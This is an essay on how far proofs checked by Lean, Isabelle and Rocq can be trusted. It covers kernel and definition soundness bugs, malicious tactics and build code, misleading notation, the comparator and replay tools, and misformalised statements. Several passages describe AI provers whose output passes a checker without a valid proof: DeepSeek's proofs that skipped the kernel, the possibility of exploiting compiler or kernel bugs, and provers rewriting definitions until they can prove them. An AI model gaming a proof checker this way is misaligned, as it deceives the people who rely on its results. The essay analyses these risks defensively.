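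It isn't obvious that a calculation could refute the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, if it were false. The pairs would stop at some point, but checking more numbers could not show that none come later. Bresolin and Mamino show that a mathematician who accepts inaccessible cardinals should still believe the conjecture if someone proves it in Lean, because Lean and the corresponding set theory prove exactly the same theorems of *second-order arithmetic*, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. This language covers much of everyday mathematics, including statements about real numbers and continuous functions, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

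### Gödel's limit

If Lean is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel proved this limit, his second incompleteness theorem, for every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it's consistent.

A stronger theory, such as set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals, can prove Lean consistent. But proving that theory consistent requires a still stronger one, and so on without end. At some point people have to accept a theory because they understand it and it has held up in use. This is also true of ZFC, so a judge who trusts ordinary mathematics has already accepted a theory on these grounds.

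Carneiro's 2026 theorem shows that accepting only proofs that avoid `Classical.choice` reduces what a judge must assume by less than logicians had expected. Even without any of the three axioms, Lean's logic with excluded middle and two universes above `Prop` can prove that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't prove that this reduced version of Lean is consistent, unless ZF is inconsistent. Most of the strength therefore comes from the type theory, which an axiom audit doesn't list.

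### Isabelle and the danger of definitions

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which is weaker than Lean's logic and lacks its universes. Ordinary set theory proves it consistent without inaccessible cardinals. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe the argument as "comprehensible to any science graduate".

But Isabelle/HOL adds *overloading*, which lets users define one symbol differently for different types. Plus, for example, can mean one thing for numbers and another for polynomials. Definitions ought to be harmless, since they only introduce names. Kunčar and Popescu found in 2014 that Isabelle accepted the following sequence:

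1. Declare a symbol c, and leave its meaning for true-or-false values open.
2. Define a type T whose members are True and c.
3. Define c to mean "T has more than one member".

If c is true, then True and c are the same, so T has only one member, which makes c false. If c is false, T has two members, which makes c true. A user could turn this contradiction into a proof of `False` in a few lines, without declaring any axiom.

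The 2005 version of Isabelle accepted circular overloaded definitions that made a value equal to its own negation. Isabelle2007 fixed this by tracking which symbols depended on which others, but it didn't follow dependencies that passed through types, such as the one from c to T and back to c.

Kunčar and Popescu's repair tracks both. It requires that definitions of the same symbol never overlap and that every chain of dependencies ends. They proved that any definitions meeting these conditions are consistent, and Isabelle2016 included the repair. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) later gave the first machine-checked consistency proof for a logic with this kind of overloading.

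AI-written proofs may contain thousands of new definitions. To judge such proofs, the definitions should be consistent and also *conservative*, which means that they allow nothing new to be proved about the existing symbols. Kunčar and Popescu also proved that definitions are conservative, by showing how to remove all of them from a proof.

### Rocq's optional axioms

Rocq leaves more of the decision to users. Its core logic doesn't include excluded middle, choice or propositional extensionality, so users add them as axioms when they need them. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command does the same job as Lean's audit.

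Some of the optional axioms are incompatible. *Univalence*, which treats equivalent types as equal, contradicts the axiom that any two proofs of the same equality are equal. Rocq also has an optional setting that makes the universe `Set` behave more like `Prop`, which contradicts excluded middle when combined with an axiom that turns descriptions into functions. Someone who merges two Rocq developments therefore has to check that their axioms are compatible, even if each development is consistent by itself.

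Another conflict took 17 years to find. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if each call works on a smaller input, because a function that called itself forever could otherwise pass as a proof of anything. In 2013, Maxime Dénès and Daniel Schepler used propositional extensionality to make Rocq wrongly count an input as smaller. The slides *Conservative Definitions for HOL with Overloading* reproduce the resulting function, which takes a proof of `True` and is typed as returning a proof of `False`. Propositional extensionality is harmless in the usual set-theoretic translation, so the fault was in the termination check, which the developers corrected in Coq 8.5.

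### How likely a contradiction is, and what would survive it

A contradiction in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals seems very unlikely. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. That record isn't proof, and AI systems have recently overturned other assumptions that researchers relied on, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But deriving a contradiction from ZFC would be one of the most important discoveries in the history of logic, so an AI prover seems unlikely to cheat on an exercise that way.

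Mistakes in the rules that developers add around a well-understood logic are a more realistic danger. The contradictions in Isabelle and Rocq both arose this way, from mistakes in checks meant to keep definitions safe. Ordinary software bugs are more likely still. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, two Lean releases in 2026 fixed four soundness problems between them.

A flaw in the logic would be harder to catch than a bug, however, because independent checkers that implement the same rules would all accept the same false proof. The slides on conservative definitions suggest that inconsistency may not matter much in practice, since honest users don't exploit it. That is less reassuring when the user is an AI system trained on whatever proofs the checker accepts, as DeepSeek's invalid proofs showed.

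If inaccessible cardinals turned out not to exist but assuming them caused no contradiction, Π₁ theorems such as Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true. If assuming them did cause a contradiction, a Lean proof alone would no longer guarantee anything, but most theorems could probably still be proved from weaker axioms. Mathematicians faced a similar problem after Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory in 1901, and they replaced the axioms and kept nearly all the mathematics.

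Showing that a particular Lean proof survives could be difficult. Buzzard insists in the Zulip Chat Archive that Wiles's own proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need inaccessible cardinals. But he reports that Carneiro has considered how to remove them from Lean proofs automatically, and that this is hard because "universes are everywhere in the theory". Mathematicians could still rely on Wiles's proof for Fermat, but if a new theorem had only a Lean proof, they would have to repair the logic and run the proof through the new kernel.

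## Tactics and the other code around the kernel

The code that reads a user's text, runs tactics and reports the result is outside Lean's kernel, and anyone can add to it. Users write tactics in Lean itself and, according to the Lean manual, can use them immediately without rebuilding the system.

### Why nobody has to trust a tactic

Suppose someone writes a tactic that cancels common factors, deriving a = b from a × c = b × c, but forgets that this fails when c is zero. For example, 3 × 0 = 5 × 0, but 3 isn't 5.

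The tactic still has to build a proof term, and the library theorem about cancelling requires a proof that c isn't zero as an input. If c is 7, the tactic can supply this proof. If c might be zero, there is no such proof, and whether the tactic leaves the input out or puts something else in its place, the term fails the type check and the kernel rejects it.

A tactic could choose its next step at random or by querying a language model. A correct term is still a proof even if the tactic found it through bad reasoning.

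LCF-style systems give users the same freedom. *A Mizar Mode for HOL* describes how Harrison added a new style of writing proofs to the HOL system, inspired by the older proof assistant Mizar and closer to how textbooks are written. He programmed it on top of the existing inference rules, "while preserving security", so people using it didn't have to trust his code.

The kernel can't protect users in this way if part of the proof never reaches it, or if other code tampers with the result. It also can't help a judge who misreads the theorem.

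### Compiled computation

Lean's `decide` tactic proves statements that a program can settle with a yes or no, such as "1,000,003 is prime". Normally Lean evaluates the program by unfolding definitions, which can be slow. With the option `+native`, Lean compiles the program to machine code and runs it. If the answer is yes, Lean accepts the statement as an axiom. This can be much faster, but the kernel never repeats the computation.

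The judge then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In *A better Lean checker*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Lean user Niels Voss pointed out that the compiler is much more complicated than the kernel and far more likely to have bugs.

The compiler may also run different code from the code the kernel reasons about, because library authors can attach a faster replacement to a definition, sometimes written in another programming language. If the replacement and the original ever give different answers, someone could use the difference to prove a false statement. Voss counted hundreds of these replacements in Lean and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct.

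The risk depends on who chooses the computation. According to the Lean manual, compiled computation is generally trustworthy inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers. The judge has to trust more code than usual, but people have vetted that code and it doesn't change from proof to proof. An untrusted prover that can compile any program could search for an input on which the compiler and the kernel disagree.

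An axiom audit shows whether a proof relies on compiled code. Up to Lean 4.28, every use of compiled code appeared under the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, `decide +native` and `bv_decide` have added a separate axiom for each computation, with `_native` in its name, so an auditor can see which results came from the compiler. The Lean developers removed the old axiom in version 4.35. Checkers outside Lean can't confirm these results because they don't have its compiler, so a proof meant for them has to avoid compiled computation.

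### Code that runs during a build

When Lean builds a file, it runs the tactics and any other code the author included, and this code can do anything the user's account allows. Rute compares the danger to the ILOVEYOU email virus of 2000, because just opening a Lean file can run its code. Voss describes an extreme case in which the file installs malware that modifies Lean itself to always accept certain proofs.

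Code can also interfere from inside the program. Lean keeps its list of accepted definitions and theorems, the *environment*, in the same running process as the user's tactics. A tactic with access to Lean's low-level functions could add a theorem to the list without sending it to the kernel. Lean would then treat the theorem as proved, even though the kernel had made no mistake. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs that the developers fixed in 2026 could be exploited only by malicious code in the same process.

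Rute writes that ordinary tactics inside DeepSeek's invalid proofs triggered a fault that let the theorems skip the kernel. Lean users had thought that an author could make this happen only by putting suspicious-looking code in front of a theorem. The invalid proofs at least looked rather empty, but Rute worries that the next fault might involve one of Lean's powerful automatic tactics, which can settle a difficult claim in one line. A reader then couldn't tell whether the tactic had found a proof or hit a bug.

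For the most extreme cases, Voss proposes building the proof on one machine and checking it on another. He recalls a suggestion that people think of Lean as a "proof compiler" rather than a proof checker. On this view, the untrusted machine runs the tactics and produces a proof term, and a trusted machine only has to check the term.

### When the display misleads

A judge also relies on the software that displays a theorem. If it displayed two different variables as x, a formula stating that they are equal would appear as x = x. The judge would think it trivial, although it's a substantial claim and possibly false.

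In *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), Wiedijk named this kind of problem after Randy Pollack, who gave the earlier warning about the software between the screen and the checker. A system is *Pollack-consistent* if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. The system in the example fails because it reads "x = x" back as a formula about one variable instead of two.

A system can pass this test and still mislead its users. If it displayed "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true", it would recover every formula correctly. In *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency*, Adams (2016) therefore also asks for *faithfulness*, which means that the displayed text has the same meaning as the formula. Kubota notes in an email that Wiedijk and Adams both tested existing systems by acting as malicious users. He thinks full protection is probably possible only in less interactive checkers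 such as HOL Zero.

Lean lets users define their own notation, which is convenient for mathematicians but can also be used to mislead readers. Rute gives an example in which a file changes the meaning of a familiar arithmetic symbol and then proves an equation that looks obviously false. The file builds without errors and passes both an axiom audit and a recheck of the stored proof. Lean has proved a true statement about the redefined operation, so this isn't a kernel bug, but someone who reads only the equation will think Lean has proved something absurd. In more advanced mathematics, the reader might not notice anything wrong.

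### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean manual distinguishes honest from malicious proof attempts by the author's intent. An honest attempt can contain buggy tactics, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system. A malicious attempt is meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

The manual treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This is sensible because a judge who hasn't read a proof can't tell an honest one from a malicious one, so it's safer to use checks that work for both. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Even if he is right about agents, the precaution is still justified, since DeepSeek's model triggered a bug although nobody had asked it to.

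The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

### Check marks, axioms and replay

The lightest check is to look for the two blue marks in Lean's editor. They rule out an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics, and they keep the user from assuming that a proof has passed while Lean is still checking it in the background. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. This is enough for everyday work, as long as the people who wrote the imported files were honest, their statements mean what they intended, and nobody has added a bad axiom.

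The axiom audit extends the check to the lemmas behind the theorem, but the judge still has to trust whoever wrote the imported files. The audit is also an ordinary Lean command that runs alongside whatever code those files contain. Rute regards it as part of the user interface and possibly buggy, and Voss points out that a file can change what the audit prints. An honest user can rely on the audit, but it's weak evidence if the prover is trying to hide something.

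The next check is to *replay* the stored proofs. When Lean builds a project, it saves the definitions and proof terms in `.olean` files. A separate tool, `lean4checker`, reads these files and sends the proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic added to the environment without a kernel check, as well as bugs in Lean's own bookkeeping, which has to track many proofs at once. With the `--fresh` option, the tool also rechecks all imported libraries, whereas a quicker run can check some files and assume that the rest are correct.

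Replay has two main gaps. The tool doesn't check that the stored files have the right format, so an attacker might be able to get past it with a deliberately corrupted file. Someone also has to build the project before replaying it, which gives malicious code a chance to run. According to the manual, "no further meaningful checks are possible" if that code takes over the computer. The developers still recommend running the tool automatically whenever a project changes, because it catches accidental bugs and deters simple attacks.

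Replay also can't determine whether a project proves the theorem the judge asked for. It would accept Rute's misleading equation, because the proof is valid for what the symbol means in that file.

### How comparator works

Comparator is the strictest of the four checks, and the manual recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. The judge writes the theorem separately, and the tool checks whether the prover has proved exactly that theorem.

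By May 2025, Lean users had built two tools of this kind, Rob Lewis's autograder and GasStationManager's SafeVerify. Rute argued that Lean needed an official version, and that its developers should treat any failure as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, then created comparator to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. In December 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) encouraged people to try it, although Rute considered it "at best, a beta version".

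To use comparator, the judge first writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem and leaves out the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem it might look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
```

The prover sends back a *solution* file with a theorem of the same name and statement, and a real proof in place of `sorry`. That proof can use as many new lemmas, definitions and tactics as the prover likes. The instructions in Lean's *Comparator* describe what happens next:

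1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, where code can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's build directory and to device files.
2. Lean's export program, also in a sandbox, writes out the result.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way. This is the only stage at which the prover's code runs.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator compares the two exports. The statement has to match exactly, together with every definition that it uses directly or indirectly.
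5. Comparator confirms that the proof uses only axioms that the judge has permitted, usually Lean's three standard ones.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel.

A solution that changed the meaning of a symbol in the theorem would fail at step 4, because its statement would no longer match the challenge. A solution that lacked the theorem, as in the DeepSeek case, would also fail at step 4. A theorem that the prover's code had inserted without a proof would fail at step 5 or 6.

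Exporting the proof makes the later steps safe because, by then, the prover's tactics have finished running and only data remains. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's `.olean` files itself, because the operating system would copy their contents directly into its memory, where a carefully corrupted file could do damage.

Step 6 runs inside comparator's own process. The developers reason that the worst possible outcome at this point is that the kernel accepts a proof that exploits one of its bugs, and the same proof would fool the same kernel in a separate process. A different kernel might reject the proof, so the manual tells judges to add the option `--paranoid` in any malicious situation. Comparator then accepts a proof only if several independently written kernels all accept it.

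An earlier version of the Lean manual described comparator with only the official kernel and suggested it for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to those cases.

### What comparator still assumes

Even after a successful run with several kernels, the judge has to trust Lean's logic and rely on at least one of the kernels to be free of whatever bug a malicious proof exploits. The code that connects comparator's parts also has to work. The challenge file has to state the intended theorem, because comparator would also accept a proof of a misstated one.

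The sandbox is another possible weak point because it depends on the operating system and the hardware. Comparator's instructions include a workaround for a known vulnerability that the Linux developers planned to fix in version 7.1. A judge can avoid relying on the sandbox by getting a solution that was built elsewhere, provided that transferring it doesn't compromise the judge's machine.

Some of the requirements are easy to break by accident. For example, the judge must not compile the solution before running comparator, because the solution's code could alter the challenge so that comparator checks for a different theorem. But a judge would naturally start by opening the project in an editor, which can be enough to run its code. A cautious judge should therefore write and check the challenge on a clean machine before opening anything the prover sent.

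Comparator also gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge asks for an answer as well as a proof. The judge leaves a definition open for the prover to fill in. This works well if the challenge asks for a number greater than 37 and the prover fills in 38. But if the challenge asks whether a conjecture is true, the prover might fill in a restatement of the conjecture instead of a yes or no, and the required proof would be valid but useless. The developers insist that someone, possibly a person, also check the filled-in definitions. The Olympiad problems that asked AlphaProof to "find all functions" raise the same issue, since a description of the answer can be correct without answering the question.

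### Rechecking a whole project with `lake check`

People who want to recheck their own project, or one whose statements they have already read, have little reason to set up a challenge. Lean 4.35 introduced a simpler command for them, `lake check`. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the command runs in a sandbox, where it exports a whole development and rechecks it with the official kernel, separated from the rest of Lean. The option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` turns the sandbox off.

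With `--paranoid`, `lake check` also runs the four other kernels that come with Lean and a specially built version of the official one. That version is designed to stop if a bug corrupts its memory, rather than continue and perhaps return a wrong answer.

`lake check` improves on a plain replay because it exports the proofs and isolates the code that produced them. It rechecks whatever the project contains, so it doesn't replace comparator when the prover wrote the theorem's statement. A judge would still have to check that the theorem is the intended one.

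These checks take time, and people disagree about when they are worth it. Chris Bailey, who wrote a guide to building Lean checkers, replied to Rute in 2025 that a full replay suits high-profile results but is too slow for training an AI model. He expected AI developers to choose their own compromises between speed and certainty. That may be realistic, but DeepSeek's invalid proofs show the risk of giving up certainty for speed.

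Size is becoming a problem even for final checks. For example, Sutherland's comparator run hadn't finished when he reported on the Riemann proof on the day of its release. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that can recheck just the parts that have changed.

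Many AI-written proofs are now small enough to check, but people still have to run the checks. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November 2026 that many of the papers in OpenAI's release had not yet been through all the tests he recommends for AI-generated Lean code. He had no reason to think that any would fail, and nothing prevented people from running the tests.

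## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Comparator confirms that a prover has proved the theorem in the judge's challenge file, but not that this theorem is the intended one. The judge has to answer that question, the second of Pollack's two, some other way. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean, uses the word *misformalisation* for a formal statement that does not capture the intended one.

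### False statements and easy ones

Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and repairing it takes some care. Requiring only a to be positive still leaves the statement false, because 5³ + 0³ = 5³. Requiring both a and b to be positive is enough, since c then can't be 0 either.

Lean compiles all of these versions. Nobody can prove the false ones, so repeated failure might make someone reread the statement. An AI system might also prove the negation of a false version, and a person who hadn't read the statement could then announce that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

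A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is harder to notice. Suppose the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem required a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ and bⁿ are odd, so their sum is even and can't equal cⁿ, which is odd. The kernel would rightly accept this short proof, and the file could still call the theorem `FermatsLastTheorem`.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has an example in which the two kinds of mistake look almost alike. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. In Lean the conclusion should be the first of these two lines:

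```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first line means that some x in the set K has a value at least as large as every other. The second means that for each y there is some x whose value is at least as large as y's, which is trivial because x can be y itself. Swapping the two quantifiers therefore gives a theorem that holds for every function, continuous or not. Even with the quantifiers in the right order, the theorem is false if K isn't required to be nonempty, because an empty set contains no x.

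### The definitions under a statement

A formal statement can look right symbol by symbol and still be wrong because of a definition. In one AI translation into Lean, the theorem was that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. This is true if all the matrices are invertible, which the textbook had taken for granted. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix, so that the operation always returns something. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean statement but doesn't contain the identity.

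In this example from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three human reviewers disagreed about the translation even though they were looking for mistakes, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

A judge has less to read when Mathlib already contains the definitions that a formal statement uses. One of OpenAI's October 2026 results is a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where they could lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves "little room for rigging". The judge can check this statement without reading the 199-page prose paper.

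The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is much harder to state formally. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that a Lean version proposed for DeepMind's collection needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Mathlib doesn't yet have several of the objects it mentions, including the cycle class map, so whoever wrote the statement had to build them first.

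Axiom's classification of finite simple groups falls in between. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents produced the proof in 24 days, and it is about 43.1 million lines long. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen further infinite families, and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family. A reader has to know what each name on the list means, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of Axiom's code contain the definitions that matter. In November 2026 he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

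Reading 5,600 lines is far easier than reading 43.1 million, and a few specialists could do it in weeks. But they must know both Lean and the groups, and the reading is easy to skip once the kernel has accepted the proof.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems, faster than people could compare the formal statements with those in the papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

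Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls it "already an impressive achievement". Someone who knew only that the paper came with a Lean proof that compiled could easily believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised formalisations of "many of the proofs", with more to come. Buzzard has the impression that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete. The other 252 or so theorems also needed checking. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the prose and Lean versions "diverge in subtle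 or significant ways".

Sometimes the main formal theorem matches the paper's but the proofs differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m, using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its proof sums a different series and so needs derivatives up to order m + 5.

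They also asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the Lean proof does not support the argument it was supposed to translate.

None of this casts doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong. A judge who only wants to know whether the final theorem holds can ignore the prose proof. Anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper should look up the version that Lean checked.

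Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully. It's less of an obstacle for a judge with one theorem to check, who can often ask the person who posed the problem what they meant.

### How often translations go wrong

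Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI systems produce Lean statements that compile but mean something else. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight systems translate them, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They later added two newer models, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Some of the results were:

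| System | Compiled | Passed | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

A "rejection" here is a translation that compiled but didn't pass. Three people reviewed each of the agent's 67 rejections, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors, almost a quarter of all 227 statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections in the other rows, after a trial on translations that people had already labelled.

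The agent's errors came largely from its access to Lean's error messages. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 9 of those failed the faithfulness test. When it could run Lean and revise, 203 compiled and 76 of those failed. The error messages helped the model write many more faithful statements, but they also helped it turn faithful attempts that didn't compile into unfaithful ones that did.

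One such statement concerned when an analytic function has a logarithm. The textbook's conditions are that the function is never zero and that it sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition omits the image of the loop and always holds. The translation therefore implies that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with zero removed.

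The newer models did far better. Their true error rates could be higher than those in the table, because nobody reviewed the translations that passed, the review missed about one error in six in its trial, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also told the systems not to invent definitions, so the study doesn't cover the kind of work that Axiom's statement required. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics that does include definitions, reports that earlier measures of faithfulness had the same gap.

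As translators improve, a larger share of an automatic judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are correct, and a person who checks them will mostly read faithful translations and may well start to ignore the rejections.

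People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalised 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal by hand and reviewed the results. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for misformalisations. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, all of which the human reviewers had missed. In another 7 cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. A literal translation of these would also have been false, so the translator had to work out what the mathematicians meant.

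By 2 October 2026, DeepMind's collection of open problems held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations.

### Ways to check a definition

The safest course is to use Mathlib's existing definitions instead of writing new ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib and more than 700 contributors. Many of these definitions have hundreds of theorems built on them, and a serious mistake would probably have made some of those theorems impossible to prove. Even so, a sensible, reviewed definition can differ from what a reader expects, as in the matrix example, which used only Mathlib's definitions.

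When a new definition is unavoidable, its author can test it by proving facts that ought to follow from it. Someone who defines prime numbers might prove that 2 is prime, that 1 isn't, and that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers asks for enough of these theorems to give people confidence that a definition "does mean what it's intended to mean".

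The difficulty in testing a definition is choosing facts that a wrong one would fail. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proved their sizes and that they are simple. Size and simplicity would be good tests for most purposes, but two of the families, the orthogonal and symplectic groups, contain pairs of different simple groups with the same size. A definition that confused them would pass both tests. Höhn distinguishes them by counting the kinds of elements that give the identity when applied twice.

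Two teams can also formalise the same object separately and prove that the results agree. If someone showed that Höhn's 15 sporadic groups match the ones in Axiom's library, a mistake in either version would have to appear in both. This check is weaker if the same AI model wrote both versions, since it may misread a source the same way twice. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster, would need a separate comparison.

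Comparing whole theorems this way can mislead, because any two theorems that have proofs trivially imply each other, even if one is about primes and the other about fluids. A useful comparison has to derive each statement from the other rather than prove it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues used a method that requires each derivation to use the other statement and allows only a limited search. It confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the rest undecided, so failure to find a derivation is only weak evidence that two statements differ.

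Another approach is to give a model only the Lean code, have it translate the code back into ordinary language, and compare the result with the original statement. This would probably catch the swapped halves of the extreme value theorem. It could easily miss the matrix error, because a natural translation of the Lean code is "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook. The translator also has to unfold the definitions, and for Axiom's theorem the result would be as long as a book.

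Better displays can make that reading less tedious. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI systems have formalised, shows each statement next to its source and lets readers click through to the definitions. The site warns that people still need to check whether the statements are faithful. In Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library of about 16 million lines, each definition and theorem links to the matching entry in a standard reference on algebraic geometry. Such links make the source easier to find, but someone still has to compare it with the formal version.

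### When a proof supports its own statement

Buzzard writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. He has a good point about this particular theorem, although the argument sounds circular because a proof can't show that its theorem is the right one.

If Axiom's definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and the kernel would have no valid proof to accept. The same is true of the other sporadic groups. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that no group is missing.

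A proof that every finite simple group is on the list doesn't show that every group on the list is simple. If a definition were too broad and admitted some groups that aren't simple, the theorem would still be true, and if it admitted all finite groups, the theorem would be trivial. Proofs that each listed group is simple, like Höhn's, would rule this out. Axiom's report that its agents had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments also gives some reassurance, because agents exploiting a loophole in the definitions would have had little need to fix those arguments.

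A proof is also weaker evidence that the formal statement says what was meant when the problem is hard. Suppose that 10% of formal statements are wrong, and that a fifth of the wrong ones are easy to prove while the rest are false. For known theorems, an AI system might prove 90% of the correct statements. Then 81% of all statements are correct and proved, 2% are wrong and proved, and about one proof in forty is of a wrong statement. Success is rarer on open problems. OpenAI's model solved 372 of roughly 4,000, or about 9%. If a system proves 9% of the correct statements, then about 8% of all statements are correct and proved, 2% are still wrong and proved, and about one proof in five is of a wrong statement. The 10% and the one fifth are invented, but other values give the same pattern.

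This happened with Erdős Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recounts that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the error in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. The maintainers of DeepMind's collection look for such errors by running AI provers on their statements from time to time, and they revise those that turn out to be wrong.

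Repeated failure to find a proof can also be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false goals that the AI agent missed in several rounds of reviewing its own work. One treated the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, even though the curve could rise above the rectangle. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing ever larger rewrites until people constructed counterexamples. The team now recommends rereading the statement whenever a proof stays stuck.

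All of this assumes that the statement stays fixed while the prover works. If an AI system can adjust its definitions after each failed attempt, it will tend to stop at the first version it can prove, whether or not that version is faithful. The proof is then much weaker evidence that the definitions are right. A judge can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, and Rute wants the Lean community to prepare agreed challenge files for many open problems.

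Timothy Chow replied that this is realistic for well-known conjectures but much harder for an arbitrary theorem in a new preprint. He said an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the prose, even with a cooperative author, and he suggested setting that problem aside for now. OpenAI released its 722 papers a little over nine months later.

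## Kernel bugs and the AI systems that find them

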